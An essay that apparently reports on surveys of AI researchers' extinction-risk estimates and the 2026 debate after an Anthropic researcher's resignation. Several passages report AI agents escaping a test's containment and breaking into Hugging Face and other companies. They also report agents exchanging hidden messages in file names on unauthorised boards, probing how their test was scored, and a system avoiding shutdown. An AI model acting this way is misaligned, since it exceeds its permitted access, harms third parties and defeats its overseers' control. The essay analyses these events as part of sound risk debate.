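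This is a good answer to the charge that activists had swamped the survey, but it doesn't show what everyone else thinks. In the fourth survey, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question put the risk at 10 percent or more. That is about 760 published researchers, less than 4 percent of those invited, and the share among those who ignored the email could be higher or lower. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to.

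People who attend an event about the danger are much less typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers of a Harvard event on AI and existential risk asked attendees a nearly identical question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 percent. Interviews have the same problem. In 2026, Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading laboratories. It acknowledged that it had found them through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

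### What difference the wording makes

AI Impacts gave different versions of its extinction question to randomly chosen groups of respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer to the general version was 5 percent in 2023. For a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 19.4 percent. But losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Respondents may have found the danger easier to picture when the question described how it might happen.

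Changing the answer format can matter far more. Grace discusses an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace doubts that AI researchers who wrote 5 percent meant a risk that small, since anyone who did could have written 0 or 1. She is probably right about most of them, but the experiment is a reason not to treat 5 and 10 percent as measurements.

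The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines, or of a dictator who owns them, could give a high probability. Grace accepts that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and says there is some evidence that the share is low.

Other studies set the threshold for catastrophe much lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's reasoning between rounds and can revise their answers. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. "Catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The results therefore give good reason to prepare for large disasters but very little information about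 the likelihood of extinction.

### Danger and priorities

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

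The 3 percent figure looks less like a dismissal of the risk when compared with the others, because worries were so scattered that no category reached 11 percent. The team also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, and some people in that category may have been thinking of catastrophe. The question asked only for the greatest worry, so it didn't measure how many people ranked catastrophe second. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, where people could rate every danger, 46 percent said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83 percent said the same about AI spreading false information.

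O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and for focusing on existential risk. Grace answers that their survey was weaker, with a response rate of 4 percent. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6 percent. Both figures are arithmetically right, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, but the analysis included only 4,260. O'Donovan's team offered no payment, so its sample isn't obviously better protected against self-selection than Grace's.

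Both teams' data predate the attack on Hugging Face. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and 30.4 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. With 103 respondents, chance alone could shift such figures by about ten points. In AI Impacts' larger survey of December 2024, 34 percent preferred faster progress and 34 percent preferred slower.

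Researchers agree more about safety work. In 2016, 47 percent wanted the field to give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey, put the figure at 68 percent. By the end of 2024, 72 percent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more such research. The 2021 survey defined safety broadly, to include making systems robust and trustworthy, so support for it doesn't imply a fear of extinction.

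### Professional forecasters and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute compares specialists with *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that in an earlier tournament run by the institute, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3 percent. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 percent, even though the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments.

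The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, mostly about nearer and more specific events. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI advanced rapidly. Portfolio reports that the typical panelist expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do.

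In spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Even that question isn't about extinction, since nine-tenths of humanity might survive. A Bloomberg analysis that relied on the institute's polling, published in Greek by Insider.gr as *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, concluded that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high.

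The panel's results are also easy to misreport. The institute first presented one answer as a 23 percent probability that AI would follow a "rapid" scenario by 2030. After criticism, it corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to judge, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fitted best (*Introducing LEAP*). Those predictions are very different, because someone who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario could be certain that most members will reject it.

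### Do skeptics know less about the argument?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. He reports that their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation.

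Many respondents didn't know the terms that safety researchers use. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The invoice system that avoids being switched off, described earlier, illustrates this idea. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

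Field's data don't establish his suggestion that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the word "overstated" was 0.23, which would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, and the organisation behind it also funded the survey.

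In a small experiment, Field gave each participant a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if somebody explained the argument. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a skeptic could reverse his explanation and blame their fear on ignorance.

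Most participants avoided both extremes. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, because a risk can be real and still be overstated.

### Can AI researchers forecast extinction?

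Building neural networks doesn't teach anyone to predict whether AI will end civilisation. Émile P. Torres told a reporter in 2024 that such polls "don't have a good track record". Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites 2012 research that found experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's.

The answers also contradict one another. In the fourth survey, researchers thought there was a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50 percent chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained of similar contradictions in *AI Impacts Survey* in 2023. He thought it made no sense to give AI only a 10 percent chance of being vastly better than people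 two years after it had become better than them at everything.

The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the fourth. A 19-year shift over eight years suggests that the first forecast deserved little confidence, even though researchers should change their forecasts when AI improves.

Grace accepts that the estimates are rough. She thinks they are still useful because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and because any AI policy already relies on a guess about what will happen. The surveys do refute that claim, and they are good evidence of how many researchers take the danger seriously, but not of how large the danger is.

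### Two claims about what experts believe

In April 2026 the Washington Post reported, without citing a survey, that most experts in universities and companies see "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species".

The word "imminent" makes the Post's claim easier to defend, because AI Impacts' general question has no deadline, and a researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may be thinking of the next century. Most researchers in these surveys expected the necessary technology to take many years, and very few named extinction as their main worry. But none of the surveys asked whether the warnings had scientific support, and a researcher can think something is unlikely without thinking there is no evidence for it. About half of the respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey put the long-run danger at 10 percent or more. The Post's sentence would give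 most readers the false impression that experts dismiss that danger.

The rival claim, that experts broadly expect catastrophe, fits the data less well. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent thinks humanity has a 90 percent chance of coming through. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Because a 5 percent chance of such an outcome is a serious risk, safety advocates can cite the same survey without claiming that most researchers expect disaster.

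### Yann LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun is the most eminent researcher to reject the extinction warnings outright. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start a company. Sources differ on how small he thinks the risk is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts his estimate below 0.01 percent, while Field cites a 2023 post for a figure below 1 percent.

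LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about the physical world. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he compared a large model's training data with what a four-year-old has seen. The model is trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 20 trillion bytes at two bytes each. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives perhaps 20 million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to more than 1,000 trillion bytes, at least 50 times as much as the model.

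Bytes aren't a fair measure of knowledge, since an hour of looking at a wall produces plenty of them. More importantly, LeCun argues that a child learns what happens when a cup falls, and that a system needs this kind of *world model* to plan its actions. The recent successes in mathematics show that systems built on language models can go much further in some subjects than most skeptics expected. They don't refute LeCun, because a proof doesn't depend on knowing how physical objects behave.

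Many researchers share his doubts about the method. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the October 2026 Cybernews survey, 52.4 percent still thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, although 22.3 percent thought it already existed.

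LeCun's views on safety concern the systems he wants to build instead. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described a machine that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses the plan that best meets its objectives. Designers would fix some of those objectives permanently. LeCun calls such systems "objective-driven" and says the fixed objectives could include rules against hurting people. He expects engineers to refine these guardrails gradually, as they did with jet aircraft.

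This answers the invoice problem more completely than saying that machines don't want power, because the rule is part of how the machine chooses its actions. But designers would still have to turn "don't hurt people" into something the machine can calculate, and a powerful planner might find an action that satisfies the calculation and hurts people anyway. LeCun's comparison with aircraft also assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from.

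Podcasters usually repeat LeCun's claim that predicting text isn't the same as understanding the world. They tend to leave out his belief that machines will eventually surpass us by another route, which his company exists to develop. They also treat a limit on one method as a limit on current products, as Zitron did in 2024. They rarely mention LeCun's reassurance about guardrails, but it wouldn't help much anyway, because the AI agents that companies sold in 2026 were built on language models and not on his design.

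### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Their argument doesn't depend on AI failing to improve. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the time people and organisations take to adopt them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers.

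Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only what people give it access to do, and engineers already know how to limit access, monitor machines and build in ways to stop them. They think a system that misread its instructions as badly as the paperclip maximizer would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse than restrict AI to a few companies, because they fear that restriction would concentrate power and leave single points of failure.

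The slow growth in business profits described earlier fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. The attack on Hugging Face fits it less well, because it happened during a test, where customers' slow adoption of AI gave no protection. The attack supports their recommendations, since better isolation and monitoring might have prevented it, but it weakens their expectation that companies will apply such controls in time.

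O'Donovan and colleagues say their results indicate that researchers see AI as "normal" technology rather than potential superintelligence. They keep the normal-technology argument's emphasis on what people do with AI, but they apply a theory about adoption and control to a list of people's main worries. That list doesn't show whether people expect superintelligence, since somebody who worries most about misinformation may still expect it.

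Andreessen made the point more casually two years before *AI as Normal Technology*, when he compared AI with electric lighting. His comparison leaves out the serious harm that Narayanan and Kapoor expect along the way, including greater inequality and threats to democracy, and their view that governments should prepare for it.

### The extinction argument in a newspaper

Popular accounts simplify the case for worry in much the same way. On 11 September 2026, the Los Angeles Times published *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, which explained the danger to readers who had just heard about it. The article keeps an important part of the researchers' argument, that an AI system can do harm without any malice while pursuing a goal people gave it, and uses the OpenAI agents' attack as an example.

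The summary above the article, however, says that safety researchers at Anthropic put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade" above 10 percent. The estimate came from one of them, Evan Hubinger, who was talking about "the next decade", as the article itself correctly reports. A reader of the summary would think he meant by 2030 rather than by about 2036.

Such estimates also depend on conditions that headlines leave out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure beside a 50 percent estimate from Geoffrey Irving, who gave no date, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The researchers were partly answering different questions, so ranking their numbers as if they described the same event would be misleading.

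The newspaper's account also leaves a gap between an accident and extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions and destroy every major institution while some people survived. An argument for extinction therefore needs to explain what would kill the survivors. Advocates such as MIRI's staff try to do this by arguing that a superintelligence would keep competing with people for resources, or would act to stop them from building a rival. Without such an explanation, an agent that breaks into a company's computers is good evidence that AI can escape control, but not that it could kill everyone.

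## September to November 2026: a resignation at Anthropic and the response

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several. Anthropic and Meta disclosed during the summer of 2026 that their agents had also broken into other companies' systems, and OpenAI later acknowledged further break-ins (Futrelle 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, The Nation). In late August METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on boards they had built without permission. Reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control had been in the news for weeks when a researcher at Anthropic resigned on 8 September.

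### Jacob Coxon's thread

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He had helped build GPT-4o at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He said its developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that senior staff admitted more fear in private than to reporters. His colleagues at Anthropic understood the danger, he wrote, but kept going because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He hoped American laboratories would agree to slow down together, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

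The thread doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone. Coxon told CBS News that a very advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, but the ability to kill people wouldn't give an AI a reason to do so. Coxon is a better source on what his colleagues thought than on what AI will do. Marcus (2026) made this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, two days after the thread appeared. He accepted Coxon's account of opinion inside the two companies, but saw little reason to think that people there knew much about the world beyond their technical work.

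Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that pressure to win would eventually lead companies to cut corners. Some newspapers called him a whistleblower, but he didn't reveal any particular misconduct.

Leaving cost Coxon money, because Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own their shares and he said he left after four. Some critics wrongly said he was there for six weeks, and Marcus thinks the error may have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, so he had a financial stake in one of the companies he wanted to slow down. The thread seems unlikely to have been an advertisement for either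 company, though Coxon could still gain from the attention.

### How many people saw it

Mint reported more than 125 million views within days. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, recorded 169 million views and 790,000 likes on 13 September. Later that month, the right-wing writer DataRepublican gave a figure of 170 million in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) gave a much lower figure of 25 million on 11 September, which may have come from an earlier count.

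These figures apparently all come from the view counter that X displays with each post. It can count the same person more than once, and it doesn't show whether anyone read to the end. One writer's claim that over a hundred million people read the post within a day is therefore too strong. Comparisons with earlier resignations are more reliable because they use the same counter. Jan Leike's warning when he left OpenAI in May 2024 had 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's.

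Paddo attributes this to Coxon's colleagues agreeing with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct, and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" was above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His reply had 37.2 million views by the time Marcus quoted it. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

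The replies probably helped, but Coxon had other advantages. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread went up, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Television interviews followed. The summer's break-ins had also given journalists a reason to take the subject seriously that they didn't have when Leike resigned.

### What executives and politicians did

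On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an essay published the day before, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he expressed the same worries as Coxon about self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack. But Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting model training, while Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. Paddo concludes that the two men agreed about the danger and disagreed about who should control the response.

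Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development, though he had started before Coxon resigned. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman demanding answers about OpenAI's security lapses. According to The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, states and cities took up the subject too, while a bipartisan safety bill in Congress remained stalled.

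Others suspected a campaign. DataRepublican describes how right-wing influencers on X traced the funding of safety groups and found effective altruism behind many of the calls to slow down. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has long worked on building AGI, took Coxon's story more or less at face value until he and his son looked into it, and then reached a similar view. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a man who feared AGI before he joined the laboratories and chose his moment with help from a network of allies.

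The timing of the Wall Street Journal's article suggests planning. Paddo compares it to an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper agrees to wait until a set time before publishing. Companies use embargoes to launch products, and campaigners use them to release reports. Planned publicity doesn't make Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs less accurate, and several of them confirmed it under their own names. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear was sincere.

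### Did the agents only copy what they had read?

Some skeptics thought the summer's break-ins didn't support Coxon because the agents had no intentions. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* describes the Hugging Face attack as "a simulation of thought copying hacker games" and attributes its success to poor computer security. In this view, an AI system has no mind, so it can't decide to wipe out humanity. Cory Doctorow had expressed the underlying idea in December 2025, when he called AI "just a word guessing program" (quoted in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*).

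The argument is a good reason not to read the agents' messages as a record of their feelings. The agents passed messages to one another in file names. In one, an agent told another to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a character's permanent death. Singal cites this as evidence of self-sacrifice within the group. A model that has learned from gaming forums could write such a message without caring whether it survived. Ball's article in Prospect quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who says that when we equate consciousness with intelligence and language, we are more likely to see consciousness where it doesn't exist.

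Software can do harm without being conscious or intending it. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, can shut down a hospital's computers. TechCentral.ie accepts that the attack was "extremely bad", so its disagreement with Coxon is about what the attack implies for more capable systems.

If agents could only imitate attacks that people had already described, that could help defenders, who can study the same descriptions. But many organisations leave known weaknesses unrepaired, and hundreds of agents can look for them at once. Models have also learned from many stories in which machines turn against people, and if they copy what they have read, they might copy that behaviour too.

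METR's August report concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, which supports neither extreme. If the report is right, the journalist Chris Hedges was wrong to say in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* that the swarm "developed its own goals rather than those assigned to it". The agents seem to have pursued something close to their assigned goal by means that OpenAI had not intended. Safety advocates have long warned about this, and it is compatible with the view that the agents learned every technique from human writing.

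The report is also limited because OpenAI restricted what METR could examine, which Singal found surprising given the seriousness of the attack. An explanation of the agents' motives based on selected records could change if investigators saw the rest.

### Can a bridge decide to collapse?

A critic whom WIRED interviewed that September responded to the claim that OpenAI's models "went rogue" by comparing them to a bridge. When a bridge collapses, the critic said, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. Dave Moskovitz (2026) posted the passage on Mastodon under the interview's headline, which describes the talk of doom as "meant to distract us".

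Timnit Gebru had made a similar objection before the summer's incidents. When people talk about something so powerful that it has its own agency, she said, "we are asking the machine to be ethical" (She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored*). Thomas Dekeyser, who wrote a history of people refusing new machines, said on American radio that the company itself had produced the conditions in which an agent goes rogue (NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026)). The Contrarian borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets people pass blame along until it reaches something nobody can hold responsible.

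They are right about responsibility. OpenAI chose to test its agents' ability to hack, built the system that was supposed to contain them, and didn't notice when they got out. A dog's owner is to blame when it bites a neighbour, and if the dog's character matters at all, it increases the owner's duty to keep it on a lead.

But the bridge comparison is less helpful for preventing the next accident. Engineers who investigate a collapse examine the steel and the loads to learn why the structure failed, so that they can build a safer one. METR did something similar when it read the agents' messages. Unlike a bridge, an agent can also respond to a repair. If a company blocks one way out of a test, an agent may look for another, so the company needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. We can say an agent is trying to achieve something without thinking it is sentient, as we do when we say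 a chess program is trying to win.

There is also reason to doubt that talk of rogue AI shielded the companies from blame in September. Blumenthal addressed his questions to Altman. Coxon, who expected AI to become capable of acquiring "real power and resources", began by saying that neither company was acting responsibly. The criticism applies better to OpenAI's own publicity, which, according to The Contrarian, hinted that an all-powerful AI had already arrived. A company benefits if the public remembers a mysterious swarm rather than the weak containment.

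The comparison even supports some of the safety advocates' demands. The critic said that people need permits to build a bridge. ControlAI has different reasons for wanting advanced AI licensed, but a permit that required companies to prove they could contain their agents would address both concerns.

### Does a shared background explain the fear?

Many critics looked instead at the community Coxon came from. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had spent his formative years in rationalist circles in London. In a New York Times column that Singal quotes, Cal Newport wrote that the apocalyptic tone of leading AI figures was "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I." and not a sign that they had seen evidence the rest of us hadn't. On 22 September, he and the science writer Adam Becker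 discussed the origins of such ideas in Dreaming Against The Machine's *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026).

Gebru and Émile P. Torres had already developed a broader version of this argument. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They explain in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that naming each movement every time was unmanageable, because one person, such as Nick Bostrom, often belongs to several. Gebru said she was mainly interested in how eugenics had influenced the effort to build AGI. Newport uses a shared background to discount the fear of AI, while Gebru and Torres use it to criticise both those who want to build AGI and those who fear it.

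Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they share a background. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that an expert is twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is real. If three experts independently warn of it, the reader's estimate should rise to about 47 percent. If all three learned the view from the same teacher, they count as one expert, and the estimate should rise to only about 18 percent.

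Real cases fall between these two. Coxon said he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and others presumably did too. Agreement among its staff therefore partly reflects who wanted to work there. But employees also see new models and test results, and can change their minds. Their shared beliefs are a reason to give less weight to how many of them agree, but not to ignore what they have observed.

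According to its summary, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Insiders may well be too impressed by their own work. But Marcus, Pinker and Zitron also made wrong predictions about AI, mostly by expecting too little, so a poor record isn't confined to insiders.

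Hinton and Bengio are harder to fit into the common-origin argument. Both worked on neural networks for decades before the rationalist community formed, and neither owes his reputation to it, so the fear isn't confined to that community. But they aren't fully independent of it, because the arguments about goals and control that they now discuss had circulated there for years. They also work in the same field and signed the same statement. Their example doesn't show that expertise in neural networks leads people to the fear, since Yann LeCun has much the same technical background and rejects their conclusion.

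Hinton's support for Hubinger's figure is weaker evidence than it seemed on television. When Victoria Derbyshire asked him about the figure on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, he called it "not unreasonable", and she replied, "Wow. Oh my god." He was responding to Hubinger's estimate rather than offering a new one. Andrew Doyle cited an estimate by Hinton of 10 to 20 percent within thirty years, which would be about 3.5 to 7 percent in the first ten if the risk were spread evenly. Hubinger's figure is higher, though Hinton may have become more worried or may expect most of the danger to come early.

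In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as the rest. They can't all have got the idea from friends in Berkeley, although many had probably seen it in the news.

### The "weirdo" argument

Several critics described the community in much harsher terms. Becker's solo episode of Dreaming Against The Machine on 20 October was titled *The AI Doom Sex Cult* (2026). Three days later, Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, claimed that everyone else in the field was, in effect, a smokescreen for the Berkeley group. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compared safety researchers to bloggers paid to imagine superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while nobody studies whether drones might hit passenger jets.

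Singal calls this the "Weirdo Argument". He agrees that polyamory and sex parties are part of life in some rationalist circles, but says they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He also objects to Newport's contrast between the rationalists and calmer figures such as the Chinese government and Jensen Huang, because few people have more to lose from public alarm about AI than Huang, who runs Nvidia. Singal discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows people in these communities, so he isn't neutral, but his point doesn't depend on his neutrality.

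The critics have a stronger case about power. Greenwood's comparison is about who should write the rules, and aviation regulators do need engineers with relevant experience. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long history of the rationalists, Duncan (2026) raises abusive experiments, race science and sympathy for autocracy, and says this past matters because former members now ask for the public's trust. If a community has covered up abuse or failed to correct its leaders, governments should be careful about letting its members inspect AI companies without outside checks.

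Even that would not settle whether the danger is real. OpenAI had reason to play down the attack on Hugging Face, but confirmed it in its own disclosure. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who finds much of the rationalists' thinking absurd, says the number of them who predict doom "gives me a lot of pause". He adds that the absurdity of their ideas does not mean that "AI is fine".

### Where do the percentages come from?

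Marshall had been equally unimpressed by the estimates that AI researchers posted after the resignation. In another piece for Talking Points Memo, he compares them to the thinking of venture capitalists, who fund ten start-ups with wild promises because one might succeed. He suggests that people used to thinking this way put probabilities on things they cannot measure. Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology complains that adding a percentage makes these predictions look like mathematics.

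They are right that nobody calculated Hubinger's 10 percent. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses burn every year, but there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Still, the figure means that he would be no more surprised by extinction than by drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. It mostly describes Hubinger's own belief, but that belief matters because he leads alignment research at a company that is trying to build the technology.

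If the probability is unknowable, critics can't know that it is low either. Marcus confidently rules out extinction by 2030 in his headline. His reasons include that machines are currently neither superintelligent nor trying to take over, and that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how they would kill every human being. Those reasons are stronger for the next four years than for the next forty. Kantrowitz is more cautious, and says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely.

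Some decisions also don't need an exact number. Someone who thinks the chance is between 0.1 and 10 percent is very uncertain, but every value in that range is far above the 1 in 10 million that Huw Price would accept. Someone with no range at all can't use his rule, and evidence about particular failures matters more to them than any survey of insiders' estimates.

In WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (2026), Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, suggested another way to describe the danger, which is to count the zeros in the number of people a disaster could affect. He guessed that AI had already reached level four (tens of thousands) or five (hundreds of thousands), and that level nine (billions) could be years or even months away. For example, a city without electricity for a week would lose water and sanitation,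 and patients who depend on medical devices would die. He was skeptical that AI could easily kill every human being.

Toyama's levels are guesses too, but they make clear which disaster he has in mind, and an engineer could check whether an attack on a particular power grid would work. Marshall suggests a similar scenario, in which a rogue system takes over the grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks out its operators. Preparing for a blackout might not help against a superintelligence, but it would be useful even if one never existed.

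### Critics of the skeptics

Futrelle's article in The Nation was the most direct attack on people he called "risk deniers". He compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches in an apartment, since anyone who sees one should expect more. That inference is sensible when nobody is looking very hard, but several companies may have disclosed incidents that summer because they had finally started searching their records. We therefore can't judge from the number of disclosures how fast incidents were increasing.

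He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who felt that the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her judgment deserves attention because she studied the incident closely, but it is unclear what the remaining half consists of. Defeating armies may be a much different step from breaking into a company's computers. She also warned that future swarms could cover their tracks better. That claim is easier to test, and it is worrying even if a takeover is impossible.

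The word "denier" suits some critics better than others. In an essay for the news site Zeteo, paired with one by Nate Soares, Paris Marx says the danger sounds like the plot of a science fiction film. Marx is right that the industry may not be the most trustworthy judge of its own technology, but a resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against the danger. Marcus rejects extinction by 2030 but insists that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. Dekeyser wants more attention for environmental damage, a form of the distraction argument, and criticises the companies for preferring to regulate themselves. Calling them all deniers is misleading because they support much of the regulation Futrelle asks for.

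Kantrowitz blames both sides. He wrote that only two opinions were getting attention: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and that such warnings are just marketing. He said their dominance would produce terrible policy. Many people held positions in between, including Marcus, Marshall and Toyama, so his complaint is about which opinions attract attention. Science and Culture pointed out that the technology press also benefits from the drama, which makes the press look more important.

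### Who changed position in the autumn?

In late September a senior editor of The American Conservative wrote that AI had made him "very worried in recent months", and that he agreed with Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist he usually mocked (The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*). Klein had persuaded him by arguing that the physical world increasingly depends on software, in which AI systems were not behaving reliably. The editor opposed a growing view among conservatives that "AI doomerism" was foolish or worse, and the magazine's executive director disagreed with him.

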